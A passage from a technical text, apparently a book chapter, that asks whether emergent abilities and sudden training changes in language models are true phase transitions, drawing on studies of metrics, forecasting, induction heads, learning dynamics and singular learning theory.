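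Later experiments tested the assumption on longer tasks. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as the words appeared one by one. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. A model that stayed at 99% accuracy on every step would have a better than 50% chance of completing 68 steps without a mistake. For Qwen3-32B, the best model in this experiment, that chance fell below 50% within 15 steps.

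Part of the reason was that earlier mistakes led to more mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues put wrong totals in the record of earlier steps, the models made more errors in later steps. Correcting the record restored much of the lost accuracy. Models that reason in writing before they answer did not have this weakness. *LongProc* (2025), a benchmark of long procedural tasks, also compared real scores with the constant-error formula. Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores fitted the formula on two tasks, but the error rate generally rose with length.

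The formula can also underestimate accuracy. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that most of the risk of error comes from a small number of key tokens and that models often correct themselves midway, so accuracy should fall much more slowly than p^L over a long text. The formula seems to be a reasonable approximation for sums with five-digit answers, but it is a poor guide to long chains of reasoning, and many of the abilities people most want to forecast depend on such chains.

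### Do users need the exact answer?

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei accepts that some jumps become smooth under another metric but denies that this makes them unimportant. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. The answer 37 may be closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and would not help test whether the model can add.

Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* argues for partial credit using the sum 100 + 278, for which 376 seems a much better answer than −9.34. But token edit distance doesn't measure numerical closeness. If each digit is one token, 376 and 978 score equally well against 378, since each has one wrong digit. Wei seems right that the choice of partial credit is somewhat arbitrary.

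His point about usefulness does not support the idea of a phase transition, though. A program that gets 77% of sums right is far more useful than one that gets 3% right, and the difference may matter a great deal in debates about AI safety. But it would matter just as much if the network had improved in small, regular steps. We can choose which score to report based on what users value, but we need other evidence to determine whether the network underwent a phase transition.

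### Could anyone have made the forecast beforehand?

Wei's other objection is harder to answer. A smooth substitute would be very valuable if researchers could use it to predict a larger model's exact-match score, but Wei had seen no substantial evidence that they could. He and his colleagues had known that the loss was improving in small models, but they had not been able to predict from it when the scores would rise. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly told Quanta Magazine that the abilities are still unpredictable, because the paper does not explain how to tell in advance which metrics will improve abruptly, or when.

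The simple formula makes it easy to forecast a large model's performance if one knows which steps make up the task. One measures p in a few small models, fits c and α, and calculates p^L for the large one. Windows on Theory observes that for many real problems, we may not know how to break the task into simpler, predictable parts until somebody has solved it. Researchers can therefore use a smooth curve to explain a jump in performance afterwards, even if they could not have predicted the jump.

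Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, showed that a forecast is sometimes possible without changing the metric. They let a model attempt each problem until it succeeded, up to 100,000 times. This allowed them to measure success rates of around one in 100,000, which an ordinary test records as zero. They trained models with between 30 million and 2.4 billion parameters, used the smaller ones to predict the largest model's score on a programming test, and report a deviation of 0.05%.

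This supports what Schaeffer and colleagues say about small tests, and Hu and colleagues agree. But Hu and colleagues disagree about substitute metrics, which they think cannot explain a sudden rise in the score people care about. Their own method does not work for multiple-choice tests, where guessing gives a sizeable score, and on some tasks the success rate grew faster than the formula allows. The forecast was also modest, because their models included one with 1.5 billion parameters, more than half the size of the target.

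Forecasting has improved since then but remains unreliable. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how 18 reasoning models would rank on difficult tests. Loss on ordinary web text gave a rank correlation of only 0.36 with the true order, where 1 would be perfect. Measuring how well each model predicted the tokens of worked solutions to the test problems raised the correlation to 0.81.

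To combine their measurements, Patel and colleagues needed worked solutions to the problems and the models' actual scores on other tests. The method can therefore show which model is closest to an ability that someone already has, but it helps less with an ability that nobody thought to test. Patel and colleagues also cite a 2025 finding by Lourie and colleagues that only a minority of scaling laws for specific tasks extrapolate reliably.

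### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found a different obstacle to predicting scores on multiple-choice tests, even though these tests don't require a long answer. They examined five model families on twelve benchmarks and traced how the loss on each question is turned into a score. The calculation starts with the probability the model gives the correct option among all possible tokens. It then rescales the probabilities so that those of the available options add up to 1, and finally checks whether the correct option has the highest.

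For each question, they calculated the correlation between the result of each step and the computation used in training. On ARC Challenge, their main example, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the start. After the rescaling only 40% did, and the final step lowered the correlations further.

Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4. If it spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. Even a perfect forecast of the probability on the correct answer would therefore not determine the score. In the data, the probability on the wrong options varied by orders of magnitude among cases with the same probability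 on the correct one.

Averaging over many questions does not remove the problem either. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the score changes only if one of them was close to beating the correct answer, so these shifts do not cancel out like ordinary noise. Wei and colleagues had already seen something similar in LaMDA. On three classification tasks, the loss fell for both correct and incorrect options, and the score rose substantially only at the model size where the two losses began to separate.

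The score on a single multiple-choice question can even be truly discontinuous. As models grow, the probability of the correct option may rise smoothly until it exceeds that of every other option. The score then jumps from 0 to 1 only because the scoring rule takes the most probable option as the model's answer.

The 2024 results also weaken part of the original argument. In 2023, switching to the Brier score made LaMDA's jumps disappear, which suggested that the abilities were both gradual and predictable. Schaeffer and colleagues later found that the Brier score does not restore predictability, because it too depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, so even a smooth curve can be hard to extrapolate. They suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option separately for each question, but leave open whether anyone can do this accurately.

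## Jumps with model size or data that survive a change of metric

Some jumps remain when researchers replace an all-or-nothing score with a continuous one. This rules out one artificial cause, but it doesn't establish a phase transition. A physicist would still want to know what counts as the system size, whether the change sharpens as that size grows, and whether two phases can coexist.

### A threshold in the training loss

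In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted test scores against the loss in pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict large amounts of text. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested them on 12 benchmarks at regular intervals during training. On eight benchmarks, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, where the geometric mean of the probabilities they gave to the correct next token was 11%. The four were MMLU and C-Eval, which are sets of multiple-choice exam questions, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

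For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues also measured the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and the threshold remained. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but got no better than 0.75, which is the score for assigning a probability of 25% to each of the four options (0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75). A smooth Brier curve can therefore result merely from a model assigning less probability to its wrong answers. For the word problems, they report only exact match, so the choice of metric could still explain the threshold there.

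The scores climbed gradually as the loss fell below 2.2. Du and colleagues describe this with a formula that equals zero above the threshold and rises as the loss falls below it. If the rise starts from zero, the curve has a kink but no jump, like the magnetization in Weiss's model. Measurements at intervals cannot distinguish a kink from a tight but smooth bend.

### Why scale is an awkward control parameter

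Researchers who plot ability against model size may find a steep rise, but they cannot tell whether it would be steeper in a larger system, because size is the variable they are changing. A laboratory that could cool a magnet only by making it bigger would have the same problem. It might find a steep rise in magnetization, but with only one magnet at each temperature, it could not tell whether the rise would be steeper in a larger magnet.

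Taking the thermodynamic limit doesn't turn a jump with model size into a phase transition either. A threshold at 13 billion parameters is at a finite size, so a model that grows without limit passes it. A singularity that appears only as model size goes to infinity has to occur in another variable, such as the amount or composition of the training data.

The loss can partly serve as such a variable, because models of different sizes can reach the same loss by training for different lengths of time. When Du and colleagues plotted scores against loss, all three model sizes fell on the same curve. The change is no sharper in the largest model than in the smallest, although the largest has 21 times as many parameters. By the physicist's test, this suggests a crossover.

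However, researchers cannot set the loss directly as they can a temperature, because it results from the model's size and training. The value of 2.2 also depends on the training text and the tokenizer. Berti and colleagues add that the link between loss and ability can break down completely when the test material differs from the training data.

### Limited capacity as a cause of thresholds

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, varied both model size and the share of biographies in the training text. They invented biographies of 320,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and mixed them with web text. They trained networks with 14 to 410 million parameters at four different shares. At each share, small networks recalled almost nothing from the biographies, but above some threshold size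 recall rose quickly to over 60%. The threshold was higher when the share was smaller. Validation loss, a continuous measure, also changed suddenly.

They then varied r in finer steps for a network with 70 million parameters and averaged the results over three runs. Recall was 0.8% at r = 0.25, 7.3% at 0.30, 27.5% at 0.35, 40.4% at 0.40 and 58.1% at 0.45. This looks more like a steady rise above a threshold than a jump. Longer training hardly helped below the threshold. At r = 0.2, the network still recalled almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

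Gu and colleagues explain this by the network's limited capacity, M, measured in bits. An ideal learner uses each bit where it lowers the loss most. A bit of biography lowers the overall loss by rp, where p is how often each fact comes up within the biographies, and this gain stays the same until the network has stored them all. If the loss on web text falls as AM^(−α), one more bit of web text lowers the overall loss by (1 − r)AαM^(−α−1), which shrinks as M grows. The two gains are equal at

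M₀ = (Aα(1 − r)/(rp))^(1/(α+1)).

Gu and colleagues prove that an ideal learner stores none of the biographies if its capacity is below M₀ and all of them if its capacity is above M₀ + H, where H is the number of bits they contain. They write that the best allocation of capacity can change discontinuously, but with a power law for web text it changes continuously as the network grows. Just above M₀, every additional bit goes to the biographies because it would gain less on web text, so the stored amount rises linearly from zero.

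If M₀ is 100 million bits and H is 20 million, for example, a network with 110 million bits stores half the biographies. A researcher who doubles the size of the network at each step would probably miss the range between 100 and 120 million bits and see a jump from storing none of the biographies to storing all of them.

The kink at M₀ is a true singularity, even though the system is finite. The argument that finite sums are smooth does not apply here, because an ideal learner always reaches the lowest possible loss, just as a system at absolute zero reaches its lowest energy. A real network does not train perfectly, so we expect its kink to be rounded.

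Experiments support the mechanism. The theory predicts that the frequency a fact needs to be learned falls with network size M as M^(−(α+1)). Gu and colleagues estimated α from the loss on web text, which gave a predicted exponent of 1.283. They measured 1.152. Doubling the network's size should therefore lower the required frequency by a factor of 2.4, and the measured factor was 2.2. The exponent describes how the threshold frequency changes with network size, not how recall behaves near the threshold, so it is not a critical exponent.

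The theory also implies that discarding biographies can raise recall, because each remaining one then appears more often. In a test with 1.28 million biographies, networks with 410 million parameters recalled almost none. Recall rose to about 40% when Gu and colleagues kept a random 56.25% of the biographies, but was almost zero when they kept 62.5%.

The change may sharpen with size. Between r = 0.3 and r = 0.4, recall rose from 7% to 40% in the 70-million-parameter network, but from almost zero to 80% in a 410-million-parameter network with four times as many biographies. Two sizes are too few to establish a scaling law. The larger network also had fewer biographies per parameter, which by itself makes the rise steeper under the capacity theory.

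### A transition in the structure of the data

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, propose a phase transition in which system size is a property of the data. They count an ability as emergent only if several tasks improve together and the network learns a structure in the data that explains the improvement. They trained a small transformer on an artificial language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten classes. An entity's class determines which properties it can have, so a human can walk or be stoic but cannot ring like a telephone.

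Suppose we draw a dot for every entity and every property and link two dots when the training text has combined them. If "man" is linked to "walk" and "stoic", and "lawyer" is linked to "walk", a learner could infer that a lawyer can be stoic too. With few links, the dots form many small clusters and allow few such inferences. Above a threshold, one cluster connects a large share of the dots. This is percolation, and for a large graph with randomly placed links the threshold is

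p_c ≈ 1/√(|E||K|),

where p_c is the share of possible pairs that are linked, |E| is the number of entities and |K| is the number of properties. For a single class of 90 entities and 1,800 properties, this is about 400 links out of 162,000 possible pairs. With four times as many properties, the class would need twice as many links.

Percolation on such a graph is literally a phase transition. The control parameter is the share of linked pairs, the order parameter is the largest cluster's share of the dots, and the transition sharpens as the graph grows. It is continuous, so it has no coexisting phases and begins gradually. Just above the threshold, the largest cluster's shares of the entities and of the properties both grow in proportion to the distance from the threshold. The share of pairs that a learner could infer, which is the product of the two, therefore grows as the square of that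 distance.

The network is a different system, so the claim about its abilities is model-based. Some evidence supports it. After about 10,000 training steps, a network that had only memorized the pairs it had seen could get at most about 20% right on descriptive properties, but the trained network went on to reach 30–35%, so it must have inferred some pairs. The improvement also started later when the language had more properties, and Lubana and colleagues report that their theory predicts this shift.

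Predicting how the onset shifts is a weaker test than predicting where it occurs, because the theory does not determine how many times a network must see a pair before it learns the link. The shape of the curves also changed little as the number of properties grew, so they do not clearly show the sharpening that a transition would produce. The curves follow networks over training time, which raises the question of what serves as the control parameter.

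### Two clusters of outcomes

Researchers usually train only one or a few networks at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 200 small transformers at each size to add numbers. Networks of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, their scores formed two clusters, one high and one low.

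A jump can then appear even if the chance of success rises smoothly. Suppose that successful networks score 80, failed ones score 0, and the chance of success rises evenly over five sizes:

| | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 | Size 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Average score | 8 | 24 | 40 | 56 | 72 |
| Most common score | 0 | 0 | 0 or 80 | 80 | 80 |

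The average score rises in a straight line as networks get larger, but a researcher who trains one network per size has a 57% chance of getting a curve that stays at 0, jumps to 80 and stays there. Most of the other possible curves go up and down. In the addition experiment, the most common score also jumped at a certain size, while the average changed more gradually.

Zhao and colleagues accept that jumps between clusters are real, because each network has either learned the method or not. They also found one abrupt change in the distribution itself, when high-scoring networks appeared at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer. The sharpness of this change is hard to test because layers and heads can only be added in whole numbers.

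Two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer to each sum. They also found clusters in the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B. They reinitialized its last attention layer and output layer with 80 random seeds, then resumed training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions, most copies scored near zero. With 10%, one cluster stayed near zero and another reached at least 25%, which is chance level. With more than 20%, every copy scored around chance or better. In the runs with 10% MMLU questions, the loss on MMLU also formed clusters, while the distribution of the ordinary training loss had a single peak.

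The low cluster consisted of models that had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. The MMLU threshold that Du and colleagues found might therefore be partly the point where a model learns to match letters to options. This cannot be the whole explanation, because they found the same threshold on word problems, which have no options.

Scores that fall into two separate clusters resemble the two peaks of a first-order transition. In the most suggestive case, networks learned to turn statements into questions. The examples fit both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler one, which moves the first auxiliary verb to the front. On test sentences where the rules disagree, following the correct rule gives a score of 100% and following the simpler one gives 0%. The scores of three-layer networks formed a single cluster around 70%. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, and some scored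 0%.

But networks trained from different seeds are not parts of one system in equilibrium. Water and steam in a kettle exchange heat and molecules, and their free energies determine which phase is stable. As a system grows, the less favoured phase becomes exponentially less likely, so the two coexist over an ever narrower range of the control parameter. The networks exchange nothing, and each may stay at whichever solution its starting weights and training led to. They are more like separate water droplets cooled below freezing, some frozen and others still liquid. The share of frozen droplets depends on chance and waiting time, and does not show that ice and water are equally stable.

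The question experiment fits this picture better than equilibrium does. Zhao and colleagues varied the share of training sentences that favoured the correct rule, and found both outcomes at 10%, 90% and 100%. Such a wide range of coexistence would be very surprising in a large system at equilibrium.

Experimenters could still test whether the share of successful seeds rises over a narrower range of data mixtures in larger networks, by measuring it at many mixtures for several network sizes. In the Qwen experiments, the 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded with a smaller share of MMLU questions than the 0.5-billion-parameter one. The onset therefore moved with size, but two sizes are too few to establish how the width of the range scales.

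## Sudden changes during training: steep curve or phase transition

Many claims about phase transitions in AI concern a single network whose loss or score changes suddenly partway through training. The change is plotted against time, which is not a control parameter. A physicist measuring a magnet sets the temperature, waits until the magnet reaches equilibrium, and only then records the magnetization. The phase transition is a property of those equilibrium values.

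A steep curve over time can still be related to a phase transition. A water droplet at −10 °C may stay liquid for an hour and then freeze almost at once. The ice appears at a particular moment, but the transition between the two phases is at 0 °C, and researchers find it by varying the temperature. Bacteria in a flask also multiply along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first and then fast until the food runs out, but this growth involves no phases. To tell which of the two a training curve resembles, a researcher needs either a limit in which the curve becomes a true step or a control parameter, such as the amount of training data, with a value at which the network's preferred state switches.

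### Induction heads

The best-known sudden change in language-model training is the formation of induction heads. An attention head is the component of a transformer that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head continues repeated sequences. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, the head makes the model more likely to predict B when A appears again. This usually takes two heads in different layers. The first records at each position which token came just before. The second attends to an earlier position whose record matches the current token and copies the token at that position.

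Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They measured how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th, as a sign of how well the model used the earlier text. Early on, the difference was below 0.15 nats (units of the natural logarithm). It rose to about 0.4 nats between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and stayed there for the rest of training. A difference of 0.4 nats means that, on a geometric average, a model gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th.

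Induction heads formed in the same window. The models' overall loss also fell faster, leaving a bump in a curve that otherwise flattened steadily. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing the repeated phrase "The Dursleys", but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" each time before.

Models with a single layer, which cannot chain two heads together, did not show the sudden change. When Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that one head could take the preceding token into account by itself, one-layer models went through the change and two-layer models went through it earlier than before. In small models made only of attention heads, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the improvement from context. This is good evidence that induction heads cause the change in small models, but the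 evidence for large models is mostly correlational.

None of this bears on whether the change is a phase transition in the physicist's sense, and Olsson and colleagues do not claim that it is. They use "phase change" to mean an abrupt change in both the model's overall behaviour and its individual attention heads, "perhaps analogous to e.g. ice melting". They propose no control parameter and do not test whether the change sharpens with size.

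Their data would hardly allow such a test. They trained each model once and saved the larger ones only about 15 times, at step counts that doubled from one save to the next. The window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is one doubling, so it contains roughly one snapshot of each large model. The small models have 200 snapshots each, but they changed earlier, at about 1 to 3 billion tokens, and their learning rate was still rising until 1.5 billion. The learning-rate schedule may therefore have affected how steep the change was, but it did not determine when it happened, because the altered two-layer models followed the same schedule and changed sooner.

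*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) shows the typical shape of such a change more clearly in a smaller experiment. A transformer had to label an item using examples in its context. It first learned to choose at random between the two labels in the context instead of among all five possible labels, and the loss plateaued. The loss then dropped almost to zero as induction circuits formed, and accuracy reached 99.99%.

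### A plateau and a drop that can be solved exactly

Plateaus followed by sudden drops also occur in a network simple enough to solve with pen and paper. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) studied a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by one weight matrix and then another, with no nonlinearity in between. They showed that, for suitable data and starting weights, learning splits into separate patterns, called modes. The strength s of each mode measures how strongly input and output are correlated in that pattern.

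For each mode, the network has one effective weight leading into the middle layer and one leading out of it. What it has learned is their product, a, which should end up equal to s. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight at a rate proportional to the other weight and to the remaining error, s − a. If the two weights start out equal, the result is

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a),

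where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. The solution, starting from a₀, is

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀).

Apart from the names of the constants, this is the equation for the growth of bacteria with a limited food supply. While a is small, it grows slowly because its growth rate depends on its own size. It then rises quickly and levels off at s. In a network with one layer of weights, the single weight would change at a rate proportional to s − a, so the network would learn fastest at the start, with no initial plateau.

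The mode reaches half its final strength at t = (τ/2s)·ln(s/a₀ − 1), so the delay grows with the logarithm of s/a₀. The rise from 10% to 90% takes (τ/2s)·ln 81, or about 2.2τ/s, wherever it starts (provided that a₀ is below 10% of s). For s = 1 and τ = 1:

| Starting value a₀ | Time to reach half strength | Time from 10% to 90% | Rise as a share of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3.5 | 2.2 | 64% |
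| 10⁻⁶ | 6.9 | 2.2 | 32% |
| 10⁻¹² | 13.8 | 2.2 | 16% |

A smaller starting value moves the curve to the right without making it steeper. The curve looks steeper only if we shrink the time axis to fit the longer delay. In that rescaled time, the rise approaches a step as a₀ goes to zero, although at a₀ = 0 itself the network never learns the mode. The approach is extremely slow, since halving the rise's width relative to the delay means squaring a₀. For the rise to take 1% of the delay, a₀ would have to be about 10⁻¹⁹¹, far below what ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can represent.

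This limit also doesn't involve the size of the system. The number of neurons does not appear in the formula, and each mode follows its own equation independently of the others. The rise is smooth by the physicist's test, even though a plot of the loss can look like a staircase when the modes have very different strengths and the network learns the strongest first.

The formula fitted well when Saxe and colleagues compared it with simulations that started from small random weights. A nonlinear network trained on the same data behaved similarly, though they warn that this probably depends on the task. The formula does not model induction heads, but an induction circuit also consists of parts that are of little use without each other, so a slow start and a fast finish would be unsurprising there too. Plain gradient descent on a product of two weights produces a plateau followed by a drop, so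 this pattern is weak evidence of a phase transition.

### Phase transitions in the amount of data

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory does have a control parameter, the number of training examples n. The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every possible weight setting instead of following a path through them. After n examples, a setting's probability is proportional to its initial probability times e^(−nL), where L is its loss. This exponential factor has the same form as e^(−E/T) in statistical mechanics, with loss as energy and n as inverse temperature. Each n gives one well-defined distribution, so the objection about time does not apply.

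The total probability of a region of weight settings depends on how low the loss gets there and on how much of the region comes close to that minimum. The theory expresses this as a free energy, whose leading terms are

F = nL + λ ln n,

where L is now the lowest loss in the region. The region with the lowest F has the highest probability. The number λ, called the local learning coefficient, measures complexity. As n grows, only settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum keep much probability. If the loss rises quadratically in d directions, the volume of these settings shrinks as n^(−d/2), and λ is d/2. Where the loss is flatter, the volume shrinks more slowly and λ is smaller.

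Suppose that one region is simple and another fits better, with a loss lower by ΔL and a learning coefficient higher by Δλ. The simple region has more probability when there is little data. The preference switches when

n·ΔL = Δλ·ln n.

With ΔL = 0.01 and Δλ = 5, the switch happens near n = 4,170. At n = 2,000 the simple region is still more probable by a factor of e^18, and at n = 8,000 the better-fitting region is more probable by a factor of about e^35. The switch is smooth, with the better-fitting region's share of the probability rising from 10% to 90% over about 500 examples. If ΔL and Δλ were both a hundred times larger, the switch would happen at the same n but take only about 5 examples. A first-order transition sharpens in the same way as the system grows. The term "phase transition" is therefore well founded here, provided that the differences between regions do grow with the network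 and that the formula, which holds for large n, is accurate at the n in question.

### Bayesian and dynamical transitions in a toy model

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), Chen, Lau and colleagues compared this kind of transition with what happens in actual training. Their 18-parameter network compresses six input features, only one of which is active at a time, into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct the features from those numbers. Each feature corresponds to an arrow in a plane, and in the solutions that matter, the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. In the pentagon, the network represents five features and does not represent the sixth, while in the hexagon it represents all six.

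The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and a λ of 7, and the hexagon has a loss of 0.04819 and a λ of 8.5. The two-term formula therefore puts the switch from pentagon to hexagon at about n = 445. Chen and colleagues, who also allow for a constant in each region's free energy, predict it near n = 600. They then drew weight settings at random from the Bayesian distribution, using ten datasets for each n, and found the switch between 600 and 700. This agrees well with their prediction, but the system is tiny. By the two-term formula, the hexagon's share of the probability would take about 250 examples to go from 10% to 90%, so the switch is broad, and testing a single network size cannot show whether it sharpens in larger networks.

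Chen and colleagues also trained the network with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step on small batches of examples. The loss stayed for long periods at values that belong to the same family of polygons, and dropped suddenly between them. As the loss fell, their estimate of λ rose. Researchers in developmental interpretability, who study how networks form structure during training, use this estimate as a sign of internal change. The estimate is imperfect, and was negative for some very flat solutions, although the true λ cannot be negative.

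None of these training runs switched from the pentagon to the hexagon, although that is the clearest switch in the Bayesian distribution. The runs used 1,000 examples, and with that many the hexagon already has the higher Bayesian probability. Chen and colleagues explain that the two solutions may be far apart or separated by settings with a high loss. Gradient descent has to move between them in small steps, whereas a Bayesian learner can compare regions without moving between them. The network may remain at the pentagon much as the droplet stays liquid at −10 °C.

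Sudden drops in training need not correspond to a Bayesian switch either. In those runs, n was fixed at 1,000 while the loss went from one plateau to the next, so a change in the amount of data cannot have triggered the drops. In Saxe and colleagues' network, when the drop happens depends on the starting value a₀, which does not appear in the free energy. Gradient descent leaves a plateau because the loss slopes downwards somewhere nearby, and its update rule does not compare λ with ln n.

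Chen and colleagues nevertheless propose that every sudden transition in training has a Bayesian transition "standing behind" it, between the same two solutions. Their analysis supports this for most of the transitions they saw and is inconclusive for two. Even if the hypothesis is right, we could not use it to predict when in training the change occurs. Olsson and colleagues' models never saw the same text twice, so the amount of data did grow with training time. But the models were not in equilibrium at each amount of data, so we cannot use their loss curves to locate a Bayesian transition.

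### Sudden changes behind a smooth loss curve

A smooth average loss can also hide sudden changes, because each skill contributes little to the average. When a network learns thousands of skills at different times, the average loss can fall smoothly even though each skill improves steeply.

In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) tried to recover the separate rises by splitting the loss by example and by direction of movement in weight space. Between two saved versions of a network, the part of an example's loss change due to movement in one direction is roughly the slope of its loss in that direction times the distance the weights moved along it. They chose the directions in which the loss had the strongest curvature, added a correction for that curvature, and grouped examples whose resulting loss curves had similar shapes.

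Kangaslahti and colleagues tested the method on a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped the digits of the answers by ordinary loss, the groups largely matched the digits' positions, such as tens and hundreds, but did not isolate the digits that require a carry. The group with the most carries contained only 51% of them. When they split the loss by direction, one group consisted of 97% carries. They also counted groups with a "hidden breakthrough", meaning a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the average loss had flattened out. They found none when they grouped by ordinary loss, but 35.5% of the groups had one when they split the loss by direction.

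They got similar results with a 40-million-parameter transformer trained on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group that they could describe in simple grammatical terms. One group consisted of the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

The groups seem meaningful, because the method used no information about carries or clauses. It is less clear whether the changes are abrupt. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the point where a curve accelerates most, which even a gentle curve has. Their count of hidden breakthroughs therefore measures how late that point comes and requires no minimum sharpness. For each direction, they also discarded the examples whose loss rose along it, on average almost half of the digits in the addition task. Movement along other directions can also offset a drop along one, so the example's actual loss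 may not drop at that moment.

Kangaslahti and colleagues conclude that a breakthrough points to a naturally discrete concept, which a model either knows or does not know, "with little middle ground". Saxe and colleagues' formula is a counterexample, because a mode's strength passes through every value between zero and s as it rises. These intermediate values are easy to miss in a plot because the network spends much longer on the plateau before them.

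## Choosing an order parameter for a trained network

Physicists can tell a liquid from its vapour by measuring density, but a trained network has no equally obvious order parameter. Researchers can compute many statistics from its weights and outputs, and some will change steeply at some point whether or not anything important has happened. Evidence for a phase transition is therefore weak unless there are good reasons for choosing the statistic that shows it.

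### What an order parameter has to do

*From Approximation to Emergence* defines an order parameter for a network as a number that is close to 0 while the network memorizes and close to 1 once it has learned a structured rule. This definition is weak because a quantity can go from 0 to 1 in a system that has no phase transition. One example is the average of spins that do not interact, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

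According to the book, the statistic should therefore also track a mechanism that researchers can interpret, and its change should become sharper or more stable when they vary the data, width, regularization or computation in a controlled way. Only the sharpening distinguishes a transition from a crossover. Researchers can check the link to a mechanism by disabling what the statistic measures, as Olsson and colleagues did with induction heads.

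According to the book, an order parameter is also most convincing when it differs from the score that needs explaining. If test accuracy jumps and the only order parameter is test accuracy, calling the jump a transition just restates the observation.

Researchers should also choose the statistic before they look at the data they will test it on. This is easiest when they can derive one from the structure of the task, as with the periodic patterns in modular addition. For most language tasks, they have to search. If they try 10,000 statistics, and each changes steeply once at a random point in training, about 100 will do so by chance during the 1% of the run in which the test score jumped. Searching is fine as long as they then test the chosen statistic on newly trained networks.

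### A transition that can be solved exactly

*Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (Ziyin and Ueda, 2022) derives an order parameter instead of searching for one. Its control parameter is γ, the strength of weight decay. Weight decay adds γ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, which pulls the weights towards zero.

The smallest example has two weights in a row, u and v, whose product should match a signal s greater than zero:

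ℓ = (uv − s)² + γ(u² + v²).

For any given product, the penalty is smallest when the two weights are equal. Setting v = u gives

ℓ = u⁴ − 2(s − γ)u² + s².

If γ is below s, the loss is lowest at u² = s − γ. If γ is at least s, the loss can't fall below s², so its minimum is at u = 0 and the network learns nothing. With s = 1, the best u is 0.1 at γ = 0.99 and 0.01 at γ = 0.9999. As γ approaches s from below, u goes to zero with exponent 1/2, like the magnetization in Weiss's model.

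The network computes the product uv, which equals s − γ and so vanishes with exponent 1. Both u and uv separate the two phases, but they give different exponents. We therefore can't compare a measured exponent with one from physics until we know that the network's order parameter corresponds to the physical one.

This singularity can occur in a finite system because it comes from exact minimization, which corresponds to zero temperature. The kink in Gu and colleagues' capacity theory has the same origin. Noise smooths out the singularity. At γ = s, the loss near u = 0 rises only as u⁴, so noise at temperature T leaves u with a typical size of about T^(1/4), which shrinks only tenfold when T is reduced by a factor of ten thousand.

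Ziyin and Ueda prove a more general result for linear networks with many neurons and random noise in their hidden layers. With one hidden layer, the transition happens where γ equals the strength of the correlation between input and output, however many parameters the network has. They consider this an advantage over theories that hold only for infinitely large networks. Checking whether the transition sharpens as the network grows is the wrong test here, because the exact minimum is already singular in a network with two weights. An experimenter could instead check whether the transition sharpens as the training noise weakens.

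### Deeper networks

Ziyin and Ueda classify transitions with a scheme named after the physicist Paul Ehrenfest. Let L(γ) be the lowest loss at each γ. The order of a transition is the number of times one must differentiate L before the result jumps. In the two-weight example, L is 2γs − γ² below the transition and s² above it. The first derivative falls continuously to zero at γ = s, but the second jumps from −2 to 0, so the transition is second-order.

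A third weight changes this. With all three weights equal, the loss is

ℓ = (u³ − s)² + 3γu².

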